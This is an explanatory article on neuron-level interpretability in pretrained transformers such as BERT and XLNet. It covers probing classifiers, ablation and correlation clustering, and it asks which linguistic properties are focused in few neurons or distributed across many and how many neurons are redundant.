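# Redundant, focused and distributed neurons in pretrained transformers

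## What is a neuron here, and when is it redundant, focused or distributed?

A transformer is the neural network behind almost all current language models. It turns each word of a text into a long list of numbers, updates that list layer by layer, and uses the result to predict a missing word or the next one. Researchers call each number a neuron, by loose analogy with the brain. From about 2018, several groups tried to find out what single neurons in trained transformers encode, both to understand the models and to shrink them.

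Much of this work was on BERT, a model Google released in 2018. By the tests of the time, most of BERT's neurons were redundant, and some linguistic properties needed only a few neurons while others needed many. Later research on circuits, which explains a model's behaviour by tracing what it represents and how those representations connect, gave a rather different picture. The two lines of work are hard to compare because "neuron" is used for two different objects and "redundant" is defined by several tests that can give conflicting results.

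### Inside one layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a stack of layers with the same design. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token gets a vector. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two models in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), that vector has 768 numbers. Each layer then changes the vector in two steps.

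The attention block brings in information from elsewhere in the text. For each token it computes a weight for every token it can draw on, then adds up vectors derived from those tokens in proportion to the weights. After that the feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. In the original design its formula is

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

where x is the token's vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. W₁ stretches the vector to four times its length, the max replaces every negative number with zero, and W₂ brings the result back to the original length.

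Both blocks take the vector as input and add their output to it rather than overwriting it. Layer normalisation then rescales the sum, which Vaswani and colleagues write as LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the vector as a running total, called the residual stream. Whatever a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block cancels it. This description fits BERT slightly less well than the models the paper discusses, because BERT rescales the total itself after every addition, whereas those models rescale only the copy that a block takes as input.

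People use the word "neuron" for numbers at two places in this layer. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) and *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) use it for one dimension of the vector that a layer outputs, even though a whole transformer block produces that vector. BERT-base has twelve layers plus the embedding layer that supplies the initial vectors, so it has 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons of this kind. "Output coordinate" is a less confusing name for them. Circuits researchers usually mean a hidden unit in the middle of the feed-forward block, after the nonlinearity. BERT-base has 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 of these MLP neurons.

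An MLP neuron applies a nonlinearity to a single weighted sum, so it has its own incoming and outgoing weights. An output coordinate instead adds up what every block so far has contributed along one axis of the residual stream, so coordinate 300 after layer 6 includes much of what it held after layer 5. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that these axes are special in practice, even though, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the stream and every matrix that reads from or writes to it without changing the model's behaviour.

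### BERT, XLNet and how to probe them

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on two tasks, using about 3.3 billion words from English Wikipedia and a collection of books. In the main task, they picked 15 percent of the tokens at random, replaced most of them with a mask symbol, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. One in ten of the chosen tokens became a random token instead, and one in ten stayed the same, so that the model would not depend entirely on the mask symbol. In the other task, the model had to tell whether the second of two passages actually followed the first.

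Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *XLNet*, objected that BERT's mask symbol never occurs in real text and that BERT predicts each masked word independently of the others. XLNet predicts words one at a time in shuffled order, without mask symbols. For example, in one of the 24 possible orders for a four-word sentence, it predicts the second word from the fourth and the first. The words keep their true positions, so over many orders the model trains on context from both sides. XLNet-base and BERT-base have the same number of layers and the same layer width, so both have 9,984 output coordinates. This makes them convenient for comparing the effects of training.

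Neither model receives any labels for nouns or verbs. To find out whether its activations contain such information anyway, researchers freeze the model and train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts the label. Durrani and colleagues use logistic regression and minimise

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | wᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²

Here wᵢ is a word, tᵢ its correct label, and θ the probe's weights, one for each pair of neuron and label. The first term falls as the probe gives the correct labels more probability. The λ₁ term drives weights to exactly zero and so favours a few neurons, while the λ₂ term favours sharing the weight among neurons that carry similar information. Durrani and colleagues use the size of a neuron's weights to measure its importance, so how focused a property looks will depend partly on the two penalties. They set the penalties by a search whose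 score rises with the gap in accuracy between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons and falls with any loss of overall accuracy.

A successful linear probe shows that a weighted sum of activations predicts the label, but not that the model has a neuron, or even a representation, for the property. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, gives the example of a network with one neuron for every combination of colour and shape. A probe for "red" would easily succeed by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, yet it seems wrong to say the network has a feature for red.

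Ablation is the other basic tool. The experimenter sets some neurons to zero, or to another fixed value, and measures what changes. The results depend a good deal on where the experimenter measures. Durrani and colleagues run BERT as usual and zero some of the inputs to the trained probe. When they kept only the top-ranked fifth of BERT's output coordinates, accuracy at naming parts of speech fell from 96.0 to 90.2 percent. Yet a new probe trained on just 400 coordinates, 4 percent of the total, scored 95.9. Most of the drop therefore probably occurred because the old probe's weights had been fitted to inputs that were now zeroed, rather than because the remaining coordinates lacked information.

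Ablating neurons inside the running model is a different experiment, because a change in a low layer alters everything computed after it. Durrani and colleagues mention this as a difficulty for compressing a model by deleting the neurons that a probe ranks low.

### Three tests under one name

Dalvi and colleagues use an explicitly broad definition of redundancy. It covers neurons that serve the same purpose for a classifier trained on some task, and also neurons that are irrelevant to the task. This suits their practical aim of building a small, fast classifier, because both kinds of neuron can be removed. But it obscures a difference that matters for understanding the model. A neuron that is redundant in the narrow sense carries information that other neurons also carry, while an irrelevant neuron carries no information about the label under study and may be the only source of some other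 information.

At least three tests are used to call a neuron redundant. The similarity test compares the activations of two neurons over a text. Dalvi and colleagues compute the correlation over roughly 44,000 tokens and treat a strong correlation, positive or negative, as a sign that the two neurons encode much the same thing. This test uses no labels. The probe test trains a probe on all the neurons except one and checks whether accuracy on some label stays about the same. The running-model test ablates the neuron inside the network and checks whether the model's own predictions get worse.

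A made-up layer with three neurons shows how far these can come apart. Neurons A and B are both 1 on nouns and 0 on all other words. Neuron C is 1 on words that open a sentence and 0 elsewhere, and in this text sentence openers are nouns exactly as often as other words are. In the next feed-forward block a single MLP neuron computes max(0, A + B − 1). Everything later in the model gets its information about nouns from that MLP neuron, and nothing later depends on C. (Normalisation is left aside.)

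| Neuron | Similar to another neuron? | Noun probe as good without it? | Running model as good without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, identical to B | yes | no |
| B | yes, identical to A | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes |

On a noun, the MLP neuron computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Setting A to zero changes this to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the noun signal disappears from the rest of the model even though B still holds a perfect copy of it. A probe can still detect the noun, because training puts the weight on B. The example is contrived, but an MLP neuron does compute a weighted sum with a threshold, so the architecture allows it.

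C is the reverse case. It resembles no other neuron, and neither the noun probe nor the running model needs it. However, a probe trained to find sentence openers does need C, even though the model still doesn't. A result from the probe test is always specific to the label the probe was trained to find.

A published percentage of removable neurons refers to a set removed together. It cannot be found by testing neurons one at a time and adding up the results, because the noun probe, for example, can work without A or without B but not without both. The result also depends on the value that replaces a neuron's output. If a quarter of the words are nouns and the experimenter sets A to its average of 0.25 instead of to zero, the MLP neuron still gives a weaker signal of 0.25 on nouns.

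### Focused and distributed

A property is focused if a probe can read it from a few neurons, and distributed if the probe needs many. To measure this, Durrani and colleagues rank the neurons by probe weight and train new probes on more and more of the top-ranked ones, until accuracy comes within a fixed margin of the accuracy of a probe trained on all the neurons. The number of neurons needed depends heavily on this margin. On the demanding task of labelling each word with its syntactic role, a probe on BERT needed 1,500 neurons to come within half a percentage point and only 698 to come within two.

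More than one such set may be sufficient. In the three-neuron layer, nouns count as focused because one neuron suffices, although two carry the information. "Focused" means that a few neurons are enough, not that the rest of the network lacks the information.

The terms "local" and "distributed" are older than transformers. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, called a representation local if each entity has its own unit, and distributed if each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit helps represent many entities. Smolensky (1987), in *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation*, also treated concepts as patterns of activity, with single units representing something finer-grained than a concept. The neuroscientist Simon Thorpe illustrated the range in 1989 with coloured shapes, an example that Olah takes up. For four colours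 and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen neurons, one per combination. A code with a neuron for each colour and each shape needs eight. A dense code needs only four, just as four binary digits can represent sixteen numbers, but then no single neuron means much on its own. Olah argues that the last two codes, both called "distributed", use quite different strategies, and Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, called the pair of terms a poor taxonomy.

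Durrani and colleagues keep only half of the 1986 definition. They use "distributed" to mean that a property involves many neurons, which leaves open whether each neuron is involved in many properties. Circuits research started from that other half. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write that neural networks often pack many unrelated concepts into a single neuron. They explain this by superposition, meaning that the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations.

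On this account, the shortage of dimensions looks severe. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 50-layer transformer has 100 times as many MLP neurons before its midpoint as its residual stream has dimensions, and as many again after it. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a learned dictionary of 34 million candidate features to search the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. About 12 million of these features were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens, while the residual streams of large models have at most tens of thousands of dimensions. Templeton and colleagues still called their collection incomplete.

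Dalvi and colleagues concluded that 85 percent of the neurons in BERT were redundant. This seems to conflict with the view that transformers have far too few neurons for their features, which therefore have to share them. If neurons were that scarce, we would expect losing most of them to harm the network.

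## Which linguistic properties sit in few neurons, and which in many?

Removing most of a network's neurons does little harm to a probe if the information it needs sits in the few that remain, or if it sits in so many neurons that almost any sample of them is enough. Three studies from 2018 to 2020 tried to determine which is true of particular linguistic properties, such as being a noun or being in the past tense. All three relied on probes, and the neurons they counted were coordinates of the vectors that a model computes for each word, not MLP neurons. They chose which neurons to count in different ways, which affects the counts a good deal.

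### Neurons in translation models

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) studied LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time and were the usual choice for language before transformers. Some of the models translated between English and French or from German into English, and others predicted the next word. Each translation model's encoder, which read the source sentence, had 2,000 neurons.

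They named their method linguistic correlation analysis. It needs sentences with a label on every word, so they used standard taggers to label 20,000 sentences for training. They ran these sentences through the trained network, recorded each neuron's value on each word, and trained a logistic regression to predict the labels from those values. Durrani and colleagues later used the same loss, with its two penalties, for BERT. With the λ₁ penalty alone, the regression tends to keep one neuron from a group whose values rise and fall together and drop the others, so the λ₂ penalty matters for finding whole groups.

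The probability of label l for a word with activations z is

P(l | z) = exp(θₗ · z) / Σₖ exp(θₖ · z)

where the sum runs over all labels k. Every label therefore has its own list of weights, one per neuron. Dalvi and colleagues sorted each list by absolute size and took neurons from the top until they made up a given share of the label's total weight. To get one ranking for all labels together, they started with a very small share and pooled the neurons that each label contributed. Then they kept raising the share and adding the newcomers to the end of the list.

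Suppose four neurons have weights of 5, −3, 1 and 1 for "noun" and 1, −1, 2 and 6 for "verb". For each label, we select the neurons with the largest absolute weights until they make up a given share of the label's total absolute weight. A share of 50 percent selects neuron 1 for "noun" and neuron 4 for "verb". A share of 80 percent adds neuron 2 for "noun" and neuron 3 for "verb". A neuron can thus rank high because it matters a lot for a single label.

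Labels can be compared by counting the neurons that together hold 25 percent of each label's weight. By this count, nouns, verbs and adjectives each took several dozen neurons, while the mark that ends a sentence, English adverbs such as "when" and "why", and German postpositions each took fewer than ten. Among the semantic labels, months of the year took a couple of neurons and locations took many. Linguists call a category closed if it has few members and rarely gains new ones, like determiners or conjunctions, and open if the language keeps adding to it, like nouns. In these models, closed categories were focused in few neurons, while open categories were distributed across many.

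Some neurons looked quite specialised. One took strongly positive values on third-person present verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative values on past-tense verbs. Nine of the ten words that activated another neuron most were names of months, and the tenth was "presidential".

Dalvi and colleagues also trained new probes on parts of the ranking, because counting weights doesn't establish that the counted neurons are enough to predict the label. On English part of speech, a probe using all the translation model's neurons scored 93.5 percent. A new probe using only the top-ranked tenth scored 89.1 percent, and one using only the bottom-ranked tenth scored 80.6 percent. The top-ranked neurons carry more information about part of speech, but the bottom-ranked ones still carry a lot.

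A lookup table that gives each known word its most frequent tag, and unknown words the most frequent tag overall, scores 91.6 on part-of-speech tagging. The top tenth of the neurons scores lower than that, and the whole encoder scores only 1.9 points higher. A probe could therefore achieve most of its score by recognising the word itself, without using context, and much of what the ranking localises for part of speech is probably word identity. On French morphological tags, which add details such as person and tense, the full probe did worse than the table, with 88.0 against 89.5. The evidence that neurons encode more than word identity is better for semantic tags, where the table scores 84.2, the top tenth of the neurons 85.6 and the full set 90.1.

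The top tenth of neurons outperformed the bottom tenth by an average of 12.8 points in the translation models and 25.5 in the language models. Dalvi and colleagues speculated that translation models spread information more evenly across neurons. They also acknowledged that the architecture might explain the difference, since their translation encoders processed sentences in both directions and their language models in only one.

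Their other method, cross-model correlation analysis, does without labels. It rests on the assumption that networks trained separately on the same task will each develop neurons for whatever the task most requires. They split the training data into three parts, trained a model on each, and scored neuron j of model i by

score(i, j) = max ρ(neuron j of model i, neuron j′ of model i′)

Here ρ is the correlation between two neurons' activations over the same text, and the maximum runs over all neurons j′ in all the other models i′. A neuron ranks high if its activations correlate strongly with those of some neuron in another model.

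They tested this cross-model ranking by zeroing neurons in the translation model as it ran. Zeroing the top 50, or 2.5 percent, lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, by 15 to 20 points. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Removing neurons in the order given by the part-of-speech or semantic probes did less damage than removing the top of the cross-model ranking, but more than removing the bottom.

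Several of the top cross-model neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence, and others responded to conjunctions, determiners or punctuation. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) concludes that position and closed-class categories matter more for the model's performance than the core linguistic concepts that researchers usually probe for. The method may partly explain this result. If each model spread nouns over a different combination of neurons, no single neuron would have a close counterpart in the other models, and cross-model correlation would miss nouns however important they were.

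### From ELMo to BERT and XLNet

In 2020 Durrani and colleagues applied linguistic correlation analysis to the pretrained models BERT, XLNet, ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo. ELMo, a recurrent model from 2018, has 3,072 neurons, and the transformer version has 7,168. For each model and task, they trained a single probe on the neurons of all layers together.

The probes had to predict four kinds of tag. Besides part of speech, they predicted semantic tags, such as "location" or "event", and chunk tags, which mark where noun phrases, verb phrases and other phrases begin and continue. They also predicted CCG supertags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. An ordinary transitive verb has the supertag (S\NP)/NP, because it needs a noun phrase to its right and then another to its left to make a sentence. Supertagging was the most demanding task. Labelling every word this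 way comes close to parsing the sentence, and the data contain 1,272 different supertags.

In the 2018 study the group had set both penalties to 0.00001 by hand. Now they searched a grid of values and kept the pair with the highest score

S(λ₁, λ₂) = 0.5(A_t − A_b) − 0.5(A_z − A_l)

A_t is the probe's accuracy when only the top-ranked fifth of the neurons stays on, and A_b is its accuracy when only the bottom-ranked fifth does. A_z is the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties, and A_l is the accuracy with the penalties under test. The search therefore favors focus until it lowers accuracy too much.

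They then looked for minimal sets of top-ranked neurons, usually growing them in steps of 1 percent. The table gives the set sizes for BERT at two margins, the number of labels in each task, and the penalties found by the search.

| Task | Labels | Neurons to come within 0.5 points | Neurons to come within 2 points | λ₁ | λ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 400 | 250 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
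| Semantic tags | 73 | 400 | 250 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Chunking | 22 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 1,500 | 698 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |

XLNet needed as many neurons as BERT at the stricter margin. ELMo has less than a third as many neurons in total, yet it needed 368 for part of speech and 1,014 for CCG, so the size of a minimal set didn't depend only on the size of the model. The transformer version of ELMo was the outlier, with 2,365 neurons for CCG.

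A probe with thousands of inputs might memorise which tag goes with which word. To check for this, Durrani and colleagues used control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. A control task assigns each distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags, and the word keeps that tag wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and higher is better.

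For part of speech in BERT, selectivity was 14.5 points with all the neurons and 31.7 with the best 400. The full probe got about 82 percent of the random tags right and the smaller one about 64 percent, which shows that the smaller probe is less able to memorise. But 64 percent is still high for tags without any linguistic meaning, so the 400 neurons must hold plenty of information about which word is which. On CCG, selectivity rose from 7.3 to 15.1 when the researchers cut the probe to 1,500 neurons.

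### Random neurons do well on syntax

The tasks differed most when Durrani and colleagues compared top-ranked neurons with random ones, again by zeroing the other inputs of a trained probe. In BERT, the top fifth of neurons gave 90.2 percent accuracy on part of speech, while a random fifth gave only 28.5 percent. On CCG, the top fifth gave 75.1 percent and a random fifth 71.1 percent. They concluded that information about complex syntax is more distributed across the network and therefore more redundant.

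Some of the contrast between the two tasks could come from the probes rather than from BERT, because the CCG probe was penalised far less. Its λ₁ was a hundred times weaker than the part-of-speech probe's, and its λ₂ ten thousand times weaker. A strong penalty may concentrate a probe's weight on a few neurons, most of which will be missing from a random fifth of the network. If the penalty is weak, the weight can spread over the whole network, and a random fifth keeps a fair share of it.

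BERT seems to spread CCG information unusually evenly, even if the comparison with part of speech exaggerates this. The weak penalties probably don't explain all of it, because the search chose the same ones for CCG in ELMo and XLNet, where the top fifth of the neurons still did better than a random fifth. The top fifth gave 68.2 percent in ELMo, against 41.2 for a random fifth, and 76.5 percent in XLNet, against 63.7.

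### Which labels need many neurons?

Within a task, all labels share one probe and one pair of penalties, so the labels are easier to compare. The pattern matched the one in the LSTMs. In all four models, interjections and the word "to" took fewer neurons than plural proper nouns. The equating construction in "as tall as you" took fewer than names of organisations, and particles inside a chunk took fewer than the beginnings of verb phrases.

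Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023), in *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, extended the analysis to RoBERTa and to multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa. They again found interjections and months in few neurons, and nouns and locations in many. They describe this as a difference between closed and open classes, but interjections fit badly in a closed class because speakers freely coin new ones. The 2020 paper better describes the focused labels as covering function words and unambiguous words, which a probe can identify without context.

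Individual neurons in transformers can also look specialised. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) mentions two RoBERTa neurons, one in layer 9 that responds to simple past verbs and one in layer 2 that responds to present continuous verbs.

BERT and XLNet needed equally large minimal sets of neurons, but the neurons were distributed differently across labels. For part of speech, dividing 400 neurons among 44 tags without overlap would give each tag about nine. If each tag used 50 neurons, the average neuron would have to serve five or six tags. Durrani and colleagues found that XLNet used very few neurons for each label, so its neurons were more exclusive to one label, while BERT's were shared across labels. The penalties can't explain this difference for part of speech, because they were the same in both models.

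This result comes closest to the other half of Hinton and colleagues' 1986 definition, in which each unit of a distributed representation helps to represent many things. But a neuron shared between labels doesn't necessarily have several unrelated meanings. The labels compete within one probe, and the ranking ignores the sign of a weight. A neuron that only separates nouns from verbs could therefore count for both, with a large positive weight for one and a large negative weight for the other.

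The neurons selected for part of speech and semantic tags came mostly from lower layers, and those for CCG mostly from the highest layers. BERT was the exception, with part-of-speech neurons in every layer. More of its chunking and CCG neurons came from higher layers, but they were still much more scattered than in the other models. Almost none of XLNet's selected neurons came from its embedding layer on any task. When Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other language tasks in the 2023 study, the linguistic neurons moved to lower layers in RoBERTa and XLNet, but in BERT they remained in the higher layers as well as the lower ones.

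Earlier work trained a separate probe for each layer and often found that neighbouring layers scored nearly the same. Durrani and colleagues argue that a single probe over all layers separates them more clearly, because the layers have to compete. It does, but the result could mislead. The residual stream carries information forward, so a probe can often read the same property after several layers, and the λ₁ penalty favours picking one of these near-copies. A peak at layer 2 is therefore evidence that this layer has the most convenient copy, but only weak evidence that the other layers lack the information.

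### Choosing neurons by what they add

The size of a probe's weight indirectly measures what a neuron contributes. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, suspected that this measure depends too much on the penalties, the variance of each neuron and correlations between neurons. They proposed choosing neurons by how well a probe performs with them. They call this kind of work intrinsic probing because it investigates how a representation encodes a property, as well as whether a classifier can extract it.

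The task is to find the set C of at most k coordinates that maximises

Σₙ log p(vₙ | hₙ restricted to C)

on held-out data, where hₙ is the vector of the nth word and vₙ the correct value of some attribute, such as singular or plural. Trying every set is hopeless. There are about 2 × 10²² ways to choose just 10 coordinates out of 768. The obvious shortcut is greedy selection, which starts with the best single coordinate, then adds whichever one helps most, and so on.

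Even greedy selection is too slow with an ordinary probe. The first step requires training 768 probes, one for each candidate, and the second another 767, so selecting 50 coordinates takes more than 37,000 probes for one attribute in one language. Training a single probe and zeroing some of its inputs works poorly, because its weights still fit the full set. Greedy selection needs a probe that can be trained once on the full vector and then correctly reduced to any subset of coordinates, which Torroba Hennigen and colleagues call a decomposable probe.

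A probe built from Gaussian distributions has this property. For each value v of the attribute, it models the vectors of the words with that value as

p(h | v) = |2πKᵥ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (h − μᵥ)ᵀ Kᵥ⁻¹ (h − μᵥ))

where μᵥ is the mean vector and Kᵥ the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Bayes' rule then turns this into a prediction:

p(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σᵤ p(h | u) p(u)

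where u runs over the possible values of the attribute. To drop coordinate 300, the experimenter deletes entry 300 from each mean vector, and row 300 and column 300 from each covariance matrix. What remains is exactly the Gaussian for the other coordinates, so there is nothing to retrain. The price is a large model, with 296,064 parameters for each value of an attribute in BERT. To keep the covariance estimates from breaking down when examples are scarce, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues added a weak prior.

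They applied the probe to 36 languages and to attributes such as number, gender, case and tense. The vectors came from the last layer of multilingual BERT and from fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector of 300 numbers whatever its context. They measured success mainly by normalised mutual information, which is

(H(V) − H(V | h)) / H(V)

H(V) is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the vector, and H(V | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The normalised information is 0 if the selected coordinates are useless for predicting the attribute and 1 if they fully determine it. Accuracy can be misleading here when one value is much more common than the others. On Latin, the probe scored slightly over 65 percent, but always guessing the most common value scores 65 percent too, and the normalised information was roughly zero.

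Most attributes were fairly focused. Adding coordinates brought diminishing returns after about 35 of the 768 in multilingual BERT and about 10 in fastText. Two BERT coordinates separated English present and past tense quite well. With two coordinates, fastText reached an average normalised information of 0.306, about twice BERT's figure, but by 50 coordinates the gap had shrunk to 0.053. The Indic languages were an exception, as BERT's best two coordinates held more information than fastText's.

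The difference between the models is modest relative to the length of their vectors. Ten coordinates are 3.3 percent of a fastText vector, and 35 are 4.6 percent of a BERT vector. The 35 coordinates are also compatible with the 400 that Durrani and colleagues needed for part of speech. An attribute like number has only two values in most of these languages, while their part-of-speech task had 44. The 35 also come from a more lenient criterion, which stops adding coordinates when returns diminish, whereas Durrani and colleagues required accuracy within half a point of the full probe.

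The study can't confirm the contrast between open and closed classes. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues left out attribute values with fewer than 100 distinct word forms in the data, which they could not have modelled reliably. This mostly removed constructions that involve function words, which the other studies found to be focused.

The probe's assumption that activations are Gaussian is a more basic limit, because real activations often are not. Adding a badly modelled coordinate can make the probe worse. In the experiments, the estimated information sometimes fell as coordinates were added, although the true information cannot fall. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore reported the best estimate from any subset of the selected coordinates and treated it as a lower bound.

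Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, replaced the Gaussians with a linear probe. They trained it on constantly changing subsets of the coordinates, so that one set of weights works reasonably well for any subset. Formally, the probe averages its predictions over all possible subsets, and sampling makes this feasible. The better of their two versions beat the Gaussian probe in half the trials with 10 random coordinates and in 99 percent with 250. On all 768 coordinates, the Gaussian probe's estimate of normalised information averaged about −1,067, although the true value cannot be negative. The Gaussian probe's accuracy held up much better, so its main problem was extreme confidence in wrong answers.

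With the new probe, Stańczak and colleagues found gender more dispersed in Russian and Polish than in Arabic and Portuguese. This may just be because gender is harder to predict in Russian and Polish, which have three genders rather than two. The 30 most informative neurons for number overlapped significantly across English and these four languages, so at least for number, the probe's selection is not arbitrary and does not change with every dataset.

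### How much does a count of neurons mean?

In all these studies, a small share of a model's neurons is enough to predict most linguistic labels, and there is good reason to think that many different sets would work. Stańczak and colleagues trained new linear probes on random sets of neurons from BERT's last layer, for six attributes, each in a different language. The average normalised information was 0.36 with 50 neurons and 0.70 with 250, about a third of the layer, compared with 0.81 with all 768.

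Recent models behave similarly. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled, using six models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families with roughly one to nine billion parameters. A strong λ₁ penalty selected one in every 10,000 output coordinates, or about ten neurons, and a new probe on these still worked well on pairs such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". Random sets of the same size also carried a useful part of the signal, and the advantage of the selected neurons was greatest for the smallest sets. Grammaticality in these models is therefore focused enough for a probe to work well on about ten neurons, but it is also distributed, because other neurons carry it too.

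This makes any particular number hard to interpret. The choice of margin affects even the comparison between tasks. BERT needs almost four times as many neurons for CCG as for part of speech at the stricter margin, but less than three times as many at the looser one. The number of labels matters too, since a probe for 1,272 tags must make more distinctions than a probe for 44. But it can't be the only factor, because chunking has just 22 labels and still needed two and a half times as many neurons as part of speech.

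The penalties follow the neuron counts more closely. Part of speech and semantic tags had the strongest penalties and the smallest minimal sets, chunking came next, and CCG had the weakest penalties and the largest set. A weakly penalised probe may well rank neurons less compactly, so that more of them are needed to collect enough information. But the search avoids penalties that greatly reduce accuracy, so it may instead have chosen weak ones for CCG because the information is spread across many neurons. Four tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right, and a fair test would use the same penalties for all of them.

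Accuracy is a poor guide to which penalties are right. Stańczak and colleagues found that only extreme penalties had much effect on their probe. In Dalvi and colleagues' LSTM experiments, raising both penalties from zero to 0.00001 lowered accuracy on English part of speech by only 0.6 points. Weight can move between neurons that carry similar information without changing the predictions much, so two probes with nearly the same accuracy may give different neuron rankings and counts.

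The most reliable comparisons are therefore between labels within a single probe. Interjections need fewer neurons than plural proper nouns in both recurrent and transformer models, even under quite different penalties. It is less certain that syntax needs more neurons than part of speech, because the number of labels and the penalties also differed between those tasks. A figure such as 400 neurons for part of speech means little without the margin, penalties and label set used to obtain it.

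## How many neurons can be left out without loss?

In 2020, Dalvi and colleagues looked for output coordinates that a probe doesn't need. They measured general redundancy by how similarly the coordinates behave, and task-specific redundancy by how well a probe for one task performs without them. They could leave out 85 percent of the coordinates in BERT and 92 percent in XLNet by the general measure, and at least 92 percent in either model by the task-specific measure.

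Dalvi and colleagues used eleven tasks. Four were the word-labelling tasks of the previous section: part of speech, semantic tags, chunking and CCG supertags. The other seven come from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, and require one judgement about a whole sentence or a pair of sentences, such as whether a film review is positive or whether two questions mean the same thing. For the word tasks, they took activations from the pretrained models without further training. For the sentence tasks, they first fine-tuned the model (trained it further on the task) and then used only the vector of a marker token that stands for the whole input.

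### Grouping coordinates that vary together

To measure general redundancy, Dalvi and colleagues recorded every coordinate's value on each word of a text. They then computed the Pearson correlation r for each of the nearly 50 million pairs among the 9,984 coordinates, and turned it into a distance

d = 1 − |r|

which is 0 for two coordinates that vary in perfect step or perfect opposition, and 1 for two that have no linear relation. The clustering algorithm starts with every coordinate in a group of its own. It keeps merging the two groups whose members are closest on average, until even the closest two are farther apart than a threshold c. Dalvi and colleagues kept one random coordinate from each final cluster, trained a new probe on the survivors, and compared it with a probe trained on all the coordinates.

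The clustering uses no labels, but it depends on the text. The researchers describe correlations over about 44,000 tokens of newspaper text, yet the number of clusters differs from task to task, so they evidently repeated the clustering on each task's data. The table gives averages for BERT, computed from their results for individual tasks.

| Threshold c | Coordinates kept, word tasks | Score, word tasks | Coordinates kept, sentence tasks | Score, sentence tasks |
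|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all kept) | 9,984 | 93.0 | 9,984 | 85.6 |
| 0.3 | 2,566 | 93.9 | 6,289 | 85.1 |
| 0.5 | 1,211 | 94.0 | 3,708 | 84.9 |
| 0.7 | 792 | 93.8 | 1,885 | 85.0 |
| 0.8 | 758 | 93.7 | 1,217 | 82.6 |
| 0.9 | 402 | 92.1 | 805 | 61.3 |

BERT's 85 percent is the result at c = 0.7 averaged over all eleven tasks, which leaves 1,488 coordinates, or about two layers' worth. XLNet's 92 percent averages the coordinate counts for only the four word tasks. The two models barely differ when averaged the same way. In both, about 92 percent of the coordinates can be removed on the word tasks and about 85 percent over all eleven. But at strict thresholds, XLNet looks less redundant than BERT. With c = 0.1 on the part-of-speech data, the clustering leaves 6,841 coordinates in BERT and 9,019 in XLNet.

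"Without loss" also describes an average. BERT's mean score across the eleven tasks fell only from 88.3 to 88.2, because a gain of 0.8 points on the word tasks nearly offset a loss of 0.6 on the sentence tasks. On CCG, the smaller probe gained 1.8 points. Leaving out inputs can't add information, so the full probe must have used its inputs poorly, which makes it a rather easy standard to match. It had nearly 13 million weights to fit for CCG and only 150,000 training words.

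### How alike are the members of a cluster?

Dalvi and colleagues describe c in the paper as a limit on the distance between any two members of a cluster, but the clustering code in NeuroX, their published toolkit for analysing neurons, applies it to the average distance between two groups being merged. At c = 0.7, two groups can merge when the average |r| between their members is only 0.3. A coordinate that correlates with another at 0.3 accounts for 9 percent of its variance, so members of a cluster need not be near-copies. Near-copies are much rarer, since clustering at c = 0.1, which requires an average |r| of at least 0.9, removes 31 percent of BERT's coordinates and 10 percent of XLNet's on part of speech.

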